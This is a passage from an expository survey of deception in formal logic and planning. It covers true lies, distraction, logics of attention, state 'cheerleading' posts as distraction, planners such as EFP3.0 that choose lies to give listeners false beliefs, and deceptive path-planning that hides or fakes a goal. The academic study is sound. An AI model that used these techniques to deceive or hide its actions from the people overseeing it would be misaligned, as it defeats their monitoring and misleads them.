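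Only the mistrustful listener ends up right about both the coin and A, but that is because A lied. If she had truthfully said "heads", he would now believe "tails", because he automatically believes the opposite of what she says. The model also makes everyone's attitudes public, so A knows how he will react and could mislead him with the truth as easily as she could mislead a listener who believes everything with a lie.

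None of these listeners ends up with inconsistent beliefs. If a trustful agent was certain of "heads", the update turns the coin to tails in every world the agent considered possible, rather than removing the agent's arrows. Thielscher and Son's refined method does much the same. When an agent looks for itself, the update changes its worlds in the same way to match what it sees, because Fabiano and colleagues assume that agents trust their senses. This approach needs no ranking, but it leaves the trustful agent with no old view to return to if A turns out to be a liar.

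The attitudes apply only to announcements of single facts, such as "the coin lies tails", and not to Bill and Anne's statements about what they know.

### Lies that become true

Moore sentences, such as "It is raining and you do not know it", are true until someone announces them. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) study the reverse case, statements that are false before someone announces them and true afterwards. They call these true lies. Their logic leaves out the speaker, so they count any false announcement as a lie.

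It is not raining, but B is indoors and does not know whether it is. A tells him, "Either it is raining or you believe that it is raining." Both halves are false, so the statement is false in the dry world, but its first half makes it true in the rainy world. If B accepts the statement, he keeps only his arrows to the rainy world and so comes to believe that it is raining. It is still dry, so B is wrong, but his new belief makes the second half of A's statement true, and therefore the whole statement.

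The shorter statement "You believe that it is raining" also counts as a true lie under the definition. B is aware that he has no such belief, so accepting the statement removes all his arrows, and he becomes a believer in it only because he then believes everything. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore distinguish believable true lies, which are true in at least one world that the listener considers possible. The "either ... or" statement passes this test when B thinks it may be raining.

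A lie can also come true because it changes what people do. In another of their examples, two friends are hesitating about going to a party, and each hears the lie that the other is going. Both then decide to go, which makes both lies true. Modelling this requires private announcements followed by changes to the facts, since each friend's decision changes who will be at the party.

Ågotnes and colleagues begin their paper with a Chinese legend that looks like a true lie but isn't one. The general Sun Bin had the words "Pang Juan dies under this tree" carved at the site of an ambush. His rival Pang Juan arrived in the dark and lit a torch to read them. Sun Bin's troops attacked, and Pang Juan killed himself under the tree. The carving was false when Pang Juan arrived and true soon afterwards, but he would have died whatever it said, because the torch gave away his position.

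Bill can also tell a lie that becomes true. Suppose Anne honestly starts this time with "I do not know your number", which tells Bill that she does not have 0. Bill still cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4, but he says, "I know your number." Anne reasons that this would be true if he had 1, since he could then have ruled out 0 and settled on 2. She concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake. If she had 4, she would have known that Bill was lying, because he would have had 3 or 5 and could not have known her number with either. Bill can therefore infer from her announcement that she has 2, which makes his earlier claim true.

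## Distraction and drawing attention

When A distracts C from the box, the distraction affects only what C will notice later. Unlike a lie, which changes what the listener believes when he hears it, the distraction leaves C's beliefs about the coin the same. It therefore achieves nothing until A does something that C would otherwise have seen.

In the language of Baral and colleagues, A can distract C only if both are looking at the box and A believes that they are. A can signal to C only if A is looking at the box, C is not, and A believes this. A and C are full observers of both actions.

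Both actions count as world-altering, but they matter because the rules that determine an agent's grade of observer refer to whether the agent is looking:

| What A does next | C's grade if he is looking | C's grade if he is not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the box | Full observer | Oblivious |
| Peeks into the box | Partial observer | Oblivious |

Baral and colleagues treat group membership the same way. An agent who joins A's group becomes a full observer of whatever A does. One who separates from the group and watches from a distance becomes a partial observer, and one who leaves it altogether becomes oblivious.

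*An Action Language for Reasoning about Beliefs in Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2012) uses both actions in a story about a prisoner. B holds A captive, and C belongs to B's organisation but is secretly A's friend. A waits until C is present, distracts B, signals to C and takes the key. C then knows that A has the key, while B still believes that A does not. In a similar story from the later paper, a distraction also decides a physical outcome, since a prisoner who runs goes free if the guard is distracted and dies if the guard is not.

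### A peeks while C looks away

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are looking at an open box. The coin inside lies heads up, but none of them knows which side is up. B watches as A distracts C and then peeks into the box.

After the distraction, there are still only two worlds to consider, heads and tails, and C is looking away in both. The peek has the usual three events, with A as a full observer, B as a partial observer and C oblivious. The product update produces four worlds:

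- H1: the coin lies heads and A has seen it (the real world);
- T1: the coin lies tails and A has seen it;
- H0: the coin lies heads and nobody has peeked;
- T0: the coin lies tails and nobody has peeked.

The arrows are as follows:

| From | A's arrows lead to | B's arrows lead to | C's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | H1 | H1, T1 | H0, T0 |
| T1 | T1 | H1, T1 | H0, T0 |
| H0 | H0, T0 | H0, T0 | H0, T0 |
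| T0 | H0, T0 | H0, T0 | H0, T0 |

In the real world, A and B have the same beliefs about the coin and each other as when A peeked with only B in the room. C believes that nobody knows which side of the coin is up, and that this is common knowledge. A and B know that C believes this.

C's belief was true before the peek but is now false, because A's beliefs changed and C's did not. Nobody has said anything false. Whether A has deceived C or only concealed something from him depends on the definition of deception.

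By distracting C, A hid from him that she knew how the coin lay. If he had been watching, he would have been a partial observer like B and would have learned only that A knew, not how the coin lay.

In this model, all of an oblivious agent's arrows lead to "nothing happens", so C is certain that A has not peeked. This is strange, because he fully observes the distraction and therefore believes that he is not looking at the box. Someone who knew that might well wonder what A was doing in the meantime. To model a warier C, we could add arrows for him from each of the two "sees" events to both of them. He would then no longer believe that A hadn't peeked, but he wouldn't know that she had, just as Bob could not tell whether Anne had read her letter.

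If A signals to C after she has peeked, he looks at the box again but still wrongly believes that nobody knows which way up the coin is. If she then peeks again, he learns that she knows, but he thinks she has only just found out.

The result is worse if A also opened the box while C was distracted. C then looks back believing that the box is closed. If he sees A peek, which requires an open box, he observes something impossible in every world he considers possible. The update removes all his arrows, so his beliefs become inconsistent. A distraction can therefore leave an agent with a false belief that the early language cannot handle once he pays attention again.

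### Mistakes about who is watching

In the example above, B saw A distract C, but under Baral and colleagues' rules for the coin story, only A and C notice the distraction, so B still believes that C is looking at the box. Pham and colleagues begin with this situation, in which A and B are looking at the closed box and C is not, but B thinks all three are. A then opens the box and peeks.

B sees both actions and thinks that C is looking too, so B should conclude that C knows the box is open and that A knows how the coin lies. Under the original semantics, B instead concludes that C thinks the box is still closed and that A has learned nothing. B then believes that C was looking at the box when A opened it but did not see it open.

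This happens because the original semantics determines each agent's grade only once, in the real world, and uses that grade to set the agent's arrows in the event model. C is oblivious in the real world, so all his arrows from "A opens the box" lead to "nothing happens". The product update then uses these arrows in every world, including the worlds B considers possible, where C is looking.

The four-step plan that Baral and colleagues work through has the same flaw. It achieves A's goals, because B learns that A knows which way up the coin is and C notices nothing. But B misses the distraction, so B ends up with the same odd belief about C.

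Pham and colleagues correct this by attaching conditions to the arrows between events, a technique that also appeared above in the planner for lies. For opening the box, C's arrows are:

- from "A opens the box" to itself, if C is looking;
- from "A opens the box" to "nothing happens", if C is not looking;
- from "nothing happens" to itself, always.

The product update needs an extra clause saying that an agent's arrow from one event to another counts at a world only if the condition on the arrow is true there. In the real world C is not looking, so he remains oblivious. In the worlds that B considers possible, C is looking and sees the box open. After the peek, B therefore believes that C knows that A knows how the coin lies. B is still wrong about C's beliefs, but now because he is wrong about where C is looking.

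The new event models also no longer depend on the situation, so a program can build one for each action in advance. Each model has at most three events.

Buckingham and colleagues solve the same problem by adding events to ordinary event models. They sort the possible worlds by who would notice the action in each and create a separate copy of the event for each pattern of observers. Each copy can occur only in worlds with that pattern.

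In one version of the Sally-Anne story, Sally secretly watches Anne move the marble. Under the original semantics, Anne ends up believing that Sally thinks the marble is in the box, even though Anne is sure that Sally isn't watching. The new model has separate events for "Anne moves the marble and Sally is watching" and "Anne moves the marble and Sally is not watching". Only the second can occur in the worlds that Anne considers possible, and Sally's arrows from it lead to "nothing happens". Anne therefore expects Sally to look in the basket, which is the correct result.

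In another of their examples, A takes a phone call with B in the room and learns that some statement p is true. She assumes B is not paying attention, but B has bugged her phone. Afterwards both know p, A thinks B does not know it, and B knows that A thinks this.

As this example shows, the new semantics no longer guarantees that whatever full observers sense or hear becomes common knowledge among them. The original semantics could guarantee this only because no observer could be wrong about who else was attending.

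Neither repair helps with the warier C described above, because with either one, an agent who is not looking still concludes that nothing happened. Buckingham and colleagues leave for future work the case of agents who are unsure whether an action took place.

### Attending to some facts and missing others

In the coin story, C misses the peek because he is looking elsewhere. People can also miss things they are looking straight at. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in Our Midst*, showed 192 people a short video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white and the other in black. The viewers were asked to count one team's passes. During the video, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for about five seconds. Across all versions of the experiment, 46 percent of viewers failed to notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

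Viewers who followed the team in black noticed the gorilla, which was also black, more often than those who followed the team in white. About half of all viewers noticed the intruder despite the counting task, whereas distracting C in the formal language always works.

An early logic of attention, from *Announcements to Attentive Agents* (Bolander and colleagues, 2016), could not represent these viewers because its agents pay attention either to everything or to nothing. They are in effect either full observers or oblivious. Attention can differ from world to world, so agents can be wrong about whether others are paying attention, but not about whether they themselves are. The event model for an announcement has one event for each combination of a truth value and a set of attentive agents, plus one in which nothing happens. For n agents, that makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 events, or 17 for three agents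 and 2,049 for ten.

In *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, Belardinelli and Bolander (2023) let agents attend to some facts and not others, and drop the assumption that agents are right about their own attention. In their main example, Ann and Bob watch the basketball video, which shows fifteen passes and a gorilla. Ann attends only to the passes but believes she is attending to everything. Bob has seen the video before and knows she will miss the gorilla.

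Two rules determine Ann's arrows:

- Attentiveness: if she attends to a fact, every event she considers possible reveals that fact and also tells her that she was attending to it.
- Inertia: if she does not attend to a fact, no event she considers possible reveals it.

After the video, Ann believes there were fifteen passes. She still has no belief about whether there was a gorilla, and she wrongly thinks Bob has none either.

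But people who miss the gorilla are often surprised to hear about it, which suggests that they do have a belief on the matter. Belardinelli and Bolander cite research showing that people overestimate how much they would notice, and that they often believe that what they did not notice did not happen. In a second version of the logic, they therefore replace inertia with default values. A default is what an agent assumes about a fact that it does not attend to:

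| Fact | Ann's default | Ann's belief if she does not attend to it |
|---|---|---|
| A gorilla walks past | False | There was no gorilla |
| The players are wearing shoes | True | They are wearing shoes |
| All the players are wearing white | None | The same as before |

Ann now comes to believe there was no gorilla. Under inertia, distraction can leave C with a false belief only if C keeps an old belief after it becomes false. With defaults, distraction can also give someone a false belief about something they previously had no view on.

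Defaults can cause problems when they conflict with what an agent already believes. Suppose a friend has convinced Ann that there is a gorilla in the video, and she then fails to see it. Ann considers only worlds with a gorilla possible, and her default excludes all of them, so she is left with no arrows and considers no world possible. The defaults are also common knowledge, so Bob knows exactly what Ann will conclude about anything she misses.

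Belardinelli and Bolander suggest that robots could use such a model to help people. In their example, a doctor in a rescue team is so absorbed in treating a victim that she does not notice that a fire has broken out, and by default she believes there is none. The robot works out that she has this false belief, and should warn her. The logic can represent the robot's reasoning up to this point, but not the effect of the warning. Because the doctor is certain that there is no fire, the logic would need a method of belief revision to represent her changing her mind.

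### Do inattentive people notice nothing?

Both versions of the logic assume that agents receive no information about facts they do not attend to. Experiments on inattentional blindness have usually relied on people's own reports of what they noticed. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested whether these reports can be trusted. They ran five online experiments with about 25,000 participants. In some, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial an unexpected line also appeared. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, then asked everyone a question about the line, such as which side it had been on.

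As a group, people who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance on questions about the object's location, colour and shape. The researchers also showed some participants no unexpected object, to measure how readily people say "yes" when nothing is there. People tended to say "no" even when they had some information about the object.

Some of the people that earlier studies counted as blind to the object had therefore probably seen something of it. They had not necessarily formed a belief, since a person who can guess the right side when pressed may not otherwise act on that information. But the finding makes the oblivious grade look too simple for people. An agent who distracts a human guard cannot assume that the guard has taken in nothing, especially if someone questions him afterwards.

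### Attention to what others say and notice

*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) extends a logic of attention so that agents can attend to statements of any kind, including statements about what others believe or attend to, rather than only simple facts. The logic can represent someone who listens to one colleague, b, and ignores another, c, on the same subject. She attends to "b believes p" but not to "c believes p", so she learns b's opinion when b gives it but learns nothing when c gives an opinion.

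Like Pham and colleagues, they put conditions on the arrows between events, but at both ends. The condition at the start of an arrow concerns what the agent attends to, and the one at the end determines what the agent learns about its own attention. This keeps the models small. When a single fact is revealed, the size of the event model grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas any ordinary event model with the same effect needs at least 2ⁿ events for n agents.

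In one example, Ann reviews a job applicant's CV, and her lab uses an AI agent to check for bias in what reviewers attend to. Ann reads about the applicant's publications and overlooks the contributions to diversity, but believes she is attending to everything. At first, the AI agent does not know what she has attended to. When she fills in a report, writing about research and leaving the diversity field blank, the agent concludes that she did not attend to that part of the CV.

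That conclusion depends on the example treating the blank field as a truthful statement that Ann has no belief about the applicant's contributions to diversity. In practice, a reviewer might also leave the field blank because she read that part of the CV carefully and decided that it was not worth mentioning.

These logics describe what happens to agents whose attention is already limited, but no action or other event in them changes what an agent attends to. They also set no limit on how much an agent can attend to at once, although Belardinelli and colleagues plan to add one. The logic would then also have to specify what an agent attends to first when there is too much to take in.

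Limited attention makes many distractions possible. In the basketball experiment, counting passes left viewers less attention for anything else, including the gorilla, which nobody had told them to ignore. The language of Baral and colleagues has an action for distracting, but the modeler stipulates its effect. In one of their examples, A pulls a fire alarm to draw C away from his computer. Under the rules, C is then distracted, but the rules don't represent why an alarm would distract him or how long the effect would last.

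### Distracting the public

Governments can try to distract many people at once by giving them something else to read. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied this in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, using a leaked archive of emails from 2013 and 2014. The emails came from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the city of Ganzhou, and contained nearly 44,000 fabricated posts, most of them by government employees. Many observers had assumed that the Chinese government paid people to pose as ordinary users and argue with its critics online.

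Few of the posts argued with critics or discussed controversial subjects. About 80 percent were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as praise for China, its revolutionary history or the Communist Party. The posts came in bursts, some around events that might have led to protests, such as riots in Xinjiang. King and colleagues extrapolated from the archive to estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

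"How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument" (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) concludes that the posts are meant to change the subject. Arguing with a critic can draw more attention to the criticism, whereas a burst of unrelated posts gives people other things to read and discuss. The content and timing of the posts support this interpretation, but the detailed evidence comes from a single district, and the estimate of how many posts were made nationally depends on how typical that district is. The study measured what the government posted and when, so it does not establish how far readers' attention shifted.

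The posts distract readers and also give a false impression of who wrote them. A reader who ignores the praise may still conclude that many ordinary people are enthusiastic about the government.

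## Planning a sequence of actions to produce chosen beliefs

In the coin story, A distracts C, signals to B, opens the box and peeks. Baral and colleagues supply this plan themselves and check that it works. In epistemic planning, a program instead searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal that is partly about what agents believe.

The goals need not be deceptive. The research seminar report *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) lists possible uses such as tutoring systems, airport security and robots that help disabled or elderly people. It also lists cases in which one group of agents works together while keeping others uninformed or giving them false beliefs.

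### The planning problem

Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, start from classical planning, where the planner knows the full state of the world and every action has a certain effect. They replace states of the world with possible-worlds models, and ordinary actions with event models. A planning problem then has three parts:

- an initial possible-worlds model, s₀;
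- a finite set of actions, each with its event model;
- a goal formula φ, which may contain beliefs about beliefs.

A solution is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that each action can be performed after the ones before it and φ is true in s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ, where ⊗ is the product update.

The initial model depends on who is planning. Someone outside the story may know that the coin lies heads up, so only one world is marked as real. A does not know this before she peeks, so for her either world may be real. She can use an action only if it is possible in both worlds, and her plan must achieve the goal in both.

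After A peeks at the coin, two worlds are still marked, but A has no arrow between them. Bolander and Andersen describe such worlds as ones the agent cannot tell apart when she makes the plan but can when she carries it out. A does not know in advance whether she will see heads or tails, but she knows that she will find out by looking, so she can plan to find out.

### A's goal as a formula

Let K stand for "Bel(A, heads) or Bel(A, tails)", which means that A has found out how the coin lies. Her goal is:

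- K and Bel(B, K) and Bel(C, not K).

Since K has to be true, the last part requires C to have a false belief. A weaker version would replace it with "not Bel(C, K)", which is also true if C has no idea whether A knows. A planner pursues whichever formula it receives, so the modeler has to decide whether C must be wrong or merely uninformed.

### Running the plan

Baral and colleagues run the plan from a start in which all three agents are looking at the box, although by their own rule A can signal to B only if he is not looking. Suppose instead that A and C are looking at the closed box, B is not, and all of this is common knowledge. The coin lies heads. Under the newer semantics, which works out who notices an action separately in each possible world, the plan has these effects:

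| Step | What A believes afterwards | What B believes afterwards | What C believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Only A and C are looking | Only A and C are looking | Only A and C are looking |
| A distracts C | C has stopped looking, and B has not noticed | C is still looking | Only A is looking |
| A signals to B | B is looking, and thinks C is too | All three are looking | Only A is looking |
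| A opens the box | The box is open, B knows this and C does not | The box is open, and C saw it open | The box is closed |
| A peeks | The coin lies heads, B knows that she has found out, and C does not | A knows how the coin lies, and C knows that she does | The box is closed, and nobody knows how the coin lies |

The last row meets all three parts of the goal, and A has no false beliefs at any point. But B missed the distraction, so he wrongly concludes that C saw A peek. *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA* (Son, 2024) describes the opposite mistake as a general property of the newer semantics, in which an agent who wrongly thinks another is not watching will be wrong about what the other has learned.

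B mistakenly thinks C already knows that A has found out, so he has no reason to avoid mentioning it in front of C, which could undo the plan later. A could guard against this by adding Bel(B, Bel(C, not K)) to her goal. Signalling to B before distracting C would not achieve the added goal, because under the rules B does not notice the distraction even when he is looking. That order would work if the modeler changed the rules so that anyone looking at the box noticed the distraction.

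A has to signal to B before she opens the box. Otherwise B starts looking while believing that the box is closed, since in this language looking at the box does not by itself reveal whether it is open. When A then peeks into the box that B thinks is closed, the plain product update leaves B believing every statement, including K, so a program would count the goal as reached. Baral and colleagues' check excludes this case because it also requires B to have no belief about which side of the coin is up.

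A could also wait until the box is open before distracting C. C would then know it was open, and would be less confused if he looked back and saw her peeking again. The goal formula does not mention the box, so a planner would not favor this version.

### Searching forward

A forward-search planner keeps a queue of action sequences, each with the model it leads to. It takes the first sequence from the queue and checks whether the goal is true in that sequence's model. If not, the planner extends the sequence by each action possible in that model and adds the new sequences to the queue. Breadth-first search tries shorter sequences before longer ones, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one.

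The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. The coin-box problems that Pham and colleagues use for testing have 21 actions, counting "A signals to B" and "B signals to C" separately. That allows up to 194,481 sequences of four actions, although most of them are impossible.

The models grow too. In the run above, the number of worlds goes from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and finally 24. It nearly doubles each time because the update keeps a copy of the old model. The last step adds only eight worlds because nobody can peek in a world where the box is closed. (Baral and colleagues copy those worlds as well and end up with 32.)

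When the coin lies heads, only nine of the 24 worlds can be reached from the real world by following arrows, so a planner can delete the other 15 without changing what anyone believes. It can also merge worlds that satisfy exactly the same formulas.

Even simplified models have no maximum size. In classical planning, n yes-or-no facts allow only 2ⁿ states, so a search that avoids repeating itself must end. In a possible-worlds model, several worlds can agree on all the facts and differ only in their arrows, so there are infinitely many possible models. Bolander and Andersen therefore call planning with several agents semi-decidable, meaning that breadth-first search will eventually find a plan if one exists but may run forever if none does.

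### Why no program can solve every problem

*Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (Aucher and Bolander, 2013) proves that no program can determine for every epistemic planning problem whether a plan exists. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2019) describes such a machine as having two registers that each hold a natural number and a third that tracks the current instruction. The machine can add one to a number, subtract one unless the number is zero, jump to another instruction, or halt. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no program can determine for every such machine whether it will halt.

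Aucher and Bolander construct a planning problem for each machine. The initial model encodes the machine's starting position, the actions encode its instructions, and the goal is true when the machine has halted, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

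The machine's numbers can become arbitrarily large, so the models that represent them must be able to as well. Beliefs about beliefs make this possible. In *Epistemic planning*, Bolander sketches a similar proof with Turing machines, which write on an endless tape. A chain of worlds represents the tape, one world per cell, and the links belong alternately to two agents. A formula that describes a cell further along the tape needs another level of what one agent knows about what the other knows.

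That version needs three agents, or two if goals can mention common knowledge. Aucher and Bolander show that two are enough even if goals can't mention common knowledge, the agents are never wrong, and no action changes a fact about the world. One agent is enough if it can be unaware of its own ignorance.

Some restrictions make the problem decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a plan exists. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander) summarises several of these results, and *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (Cong et al., 2018) mentions the result for public actions.

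| Restriction | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| One agent, who is never wrong and is aware of what it does not know | Yes |
| Public actions only, starting from a finite model | Yes |
| No action changes a fact, and preconditions concern only facts | Yes, with at most exponential memory |
| Actions can change facts, but preconditions concern only facts | Yes, but the time needed may exceed any fixed tower of exponentials |
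| Two or more agents, and preconditions can concern beliefs | No |

With one agent of this kind, worlds that agree on the facts can be merged, so there are only finitely many different models. A public action has a single event, so the update never adds worlds. Cong et al. show that if the starting model can be infinite, the problem is undecidable even with one public action and two yes-or-no facts.

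Son states the preconditions for opening the box and peeking purely in terms of facts, such as whether the box is open, so a problem with only these actions is decidable. But a lie has a precondition about what the speaker believes, so these results don't guarantee decidability for problems that include lies. A program may still be able to solve a particular problem of this kind.

### Limiting what agents can believe

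Researchers have also made planning easier by restricting the beliefs that a planner can represent. Christian Muise and colleagues set a maximum depth for beliefs about beliefs and treat each belief up to that depth as a single true-or-false fact, so "B believes that A believes heads" has the same form as "the box is open". A compiler translates the problem into this form, and an ordinary classical planner solves it.

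The number of facts is now finite, so the search must end, but each extra level multiplies the count from the previous level by the number of agents. With three agents and a coin that lies heads or tails, there are 6 facts at the first level, 18 at the second and 54 at the third. The basic method also doesn't allow "or" within beliefs, so it cannot directly express Bel(B, K), in which B believes that A believes either "heads" or "tails" but has no belief about which.

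Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, objects to planners that require the modeler to specify how each action changes beliefs. The modeler can easily omit or misstate a complicated effect, such as what B concludes about C. A planner that uses event models computes these effects as part of the update.

Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky developed a planner that computes agents' beliefs from what they can see. The planner stores only facts about the world, and the modeler supplies a separate function that determines which of these facts each agent can see. To determine what agent A knows about agent B's knowledge, the planner computes which part of the world A sees, then which part of that B sees. It does this only when a precondition or goal requires it, so the stored state does not grow with each action.

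In the original version, agents know only what they currently see. A later version also lets them remember what they last saw, so they can have false beliefs about things that have since changed, as Sally does about the marble. The approach works well when sight determines what agents believe, but it is harder to apply to beliefs that come from hearsay or from ruling out alternatives.

### A planner that can lie

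EFP3.0, the planner of Pham and colleagues, keeps the full possible-worlds models and adds lies and bluffs to the available actions. In their main example, the coin lies tails, A is looking at the box, and B and C are not. A wants to find out how the coin lies and to make both B and C believe the opposite. She can do this in five steps:

1. Signal to B.
2. Signal to C.
3. Open the box.
4. Peek.
5. Announce that the coin lies heads.

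She has to signal to B and C because only agents who are looking hear the announcement, and she has to peek first to learn which announcement would be false.

In the example, the planner knows that the coin is tails up, but A does not know this at the start, so she could not have chosen the last step in advance. She would need a conditional plan, in which she announces "heads" if she sees tails and "tails" if she sees heads, but EFP3.0 looks for fixed sequences.

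Pham and colleagues tested the planner on coin-box problems that involve three agents and 24 actions and require a lie. They compared breadth-first search, which doesn't estimate how close it is to the goal, with a search guided by a heuristic that counts how many parts of the goal are already true.

| Length of shortest plan | Blind search | Search with heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | 0.56 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
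| 5 actions | 4.52 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| 6 actions | 35.73 seconds | 1.34 seconds |

Each additional action made blind search take about eight times as long. The earlier planner EFP1.0 ran out of memory on all three problems, and both versions of EFP2.0 reached the one-hour time limit. These failures do not show that EFP3.0 is faster. Pham and colleagues explain that the older planners could not have solved these problems because their languages do not include untruthful announcements.

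On problems without deception, a version of EFP2.0 that represents beliefs differently was often much faster than EFP3.0's blind search. On a coin-box problem that needed seven actions, it took 3.68 seconds and EFP3.0 took 144.55 seconds. EFP1.0 took about as long as EFP3.0 on that problem, but it returned wrong plans for the problems that needed five and six actions.

Pham and colleagues also tested lies in Grapevine, a problem in which agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is there. With three agents and two rooms, blind search took over half an hour to find a four-action plan, while the heuristic search took 3.41 seconds. With four agents, blind search took almost three minutes to find a two-action plan and ran out of time on three-action plans.

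The heuristic does not always help. In coin-box problems where some agents had to end up with false beliefs about other agents' beliefs, blind search found a three-action plan in 0.71 seconds and a four-action plan in 7.03 seconds, but the heuristic search ran for an hour without finding either. The heuristic can also produce longer plans. In one problem about passing on information, the heuristic search found a 14-action plan in 3 seconds, while blind search took almost six minutes to find the shortest plan, which had 11 actions.

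A's original goal shows how counting the true parts of a goal can mislead a planner. One of its three parts is true at the start, because C believes that A does not know how the coin lies. The count stays at one while A distracts C, signals to B and opens the box, and rises to three only when she peeks. If A skips the distraction, the count reaches two after only three actions, but C has then seen her peek, and no action in the story can make him forget it. The heuristic therefore favours a dead end over the preparations that A needs.

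### Learning which states are close to the goal

Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, train a neural network to estimate how many actions it takes to get from a possible-worlds model to the goal. They use a graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's connections, because a possible-worlds model is already a graph with labelled arrows.

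To produce training data, the planner explores part of the search space of some practice problems, trying actions in random order and skipping some branches. When it reaches a goal, it works backwards and labels each model along the way with its distance to the nearest goal. A single run can produce tens of thousands of examples. The network receives an encoding of the goal together with the model, because a model can be close to one goal and far from another.

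The planner then expands the model with the lowest sum of the estimated distance to the goal and the number of actions taken so far. Across 79 practice and test problems, the planner solved 75 with this sum but only 49 with the estimate alone.

Briglia and colleagues compared this planner with breadth-first search on 66 problems that the network had not seen in training. Both had ten minutes per problem. The last three rows are averages over the problems that both solved, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

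| Measure | Learned heuristic | Blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59 | 61 |
| Models expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1,001 milliseconds | 922 milliseconds |
| Length of plan | 7 actions | 6 actions |

With the network, the search expanded far fewer models, but running the network used up the time saved. Briglia and colleagues attribute the slowness to their implementation, which evaluates models one at a time instead of in batches, and regard the number of expanded models as the better measure of the heuristic. But the learned heuristic also solved two fewer problems, both in Grapevine, where similar-looking models can require quite different plans and small errors in the estimate send the search in the wrong direction.

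A network trained on only two types of problem still reduced the number of expanded models on a wider range of problems from 389 to 288 and solved as many as blind search, but it took about three times as long. On another set of 75 problems, it solved 64, while four older heuristics solved between 37 and 62.

Planners have been hard to compare because many use their own input languages, as Fabiano complained in 2021. Burigana and Fabiano describe a language for the 2026 International Planning Competition that is meant to let different planners work on the same problems.

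### When the target reasons differently

EFP3.0 can predict the effect of a lie because its listeners follow fixed rules about when to believe one. Son points out that listeners could react differently. If B is mistrustful and believes the opposite of whatever A says, the lie at the end of A's five-step plan gives him the true belief she wanted to prevent. He would have had no belief about the coin if she had kept quiet.

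A's original plan involves no lies, but it also depends on how the others reason. B has to realise that someone who peeks into an open box learns which side of the coin faces up. If he does not, Bel(B, K) is false at the end, even though A carried out every step correctly. The plan also fails if C suspects that A peeked while he was distracted, although it would still meet the weaker goal that C merely not believe K.

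C might also only pretend to look away. To allow for this, A would have to include worlds in which C is still watching among those she considers possible. The goal would be false in those worlds after the peek, and because these models have no probabilities, the planner would reject the plan even if A thought C was very unlikely to be pretending. If A leaves those worlds out, the planner accepts the plan without any warning that it depends on C's inattention.

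A conditional plan could reduce this risk. Baral and colleagues note that their language could be extended to include "if ... then" steps. A could then check whether C was looking away before she opened the box, and stop if he was not. She would need a sensing action that reveals where C is looking, but she still would not find out what he suspects.

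## Misleading by conduct: hiding or faking a goal

An agent can also mislead others without telling them anything or distracting them. Someone who sees a van heading for a bank will guess that the bank is its destination, and a driver who knows this can choose a route that leads observers to guess wrong. Planning such a route does not require the nested beliefs described in the previous section. Most work on this problem models the observer as a list of possible goals, each with a probability.

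### Inferring a goal from a path

Goal recognition means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The usual assumption is that agents avoid wasted effort, so a goal is more probable the less the observed path wastes on the way to it. Write d(x, y) for the cost of the cheapest route from x to y. If an agent started at s and is now at n, the waste for goal g is:

- waste(g) = cost of the path so far + d(n, g) − d(s, g)

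The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it does not affect the comparison. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, leave it out and use the cost difference:

- costdif(g) = d(n, g) − d(s, g)

The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. The observer's estimate then depends only on where the agent started and where it is now, so a program can calculate it in advance for every point on the map. If all goals were equally likely at the start, a common formula for the probabilities is:

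- P(g) = exp(−costdif(g)) / the sum of exp(−costdif(h)) over all possible goals h

Suppose a driver sets out for a bank 10 kilometres away. The observer thinks she may instead be going to a museum, which is 8 kilometres from her starting point and 6 kilometres from the bank. The formulas give these results:

| Where the driver is | Distance to bank | Distance to museum | Cost difference, bank | Cost difference, museum | Probability of bank |
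|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| At the museum | 6 | 0 | −4 | −8 | 2% |
| Between them, nearer the museum | 4 | 2 | −6 | −6 | 50% |
| Halfway between them | 3 | 3 | −7 | −5 | 88% |

### Hiding the real and showing the false

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war, magic and games, distinguished two ways to deceive. One is to hide the real, which they called dissimulation, and the other is to show the false, or simulation. Masters and Sardina apply this to paths. An agent hides the real by keeping several goals about equally probable, and shows the false by making a decoy the most probable goal. They measure the two as follows:

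- Hiding the real: the entropy, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), summed over all possible goals.
- Showing the false: the probability of the likeliest decoy minus the probability of the real goal.

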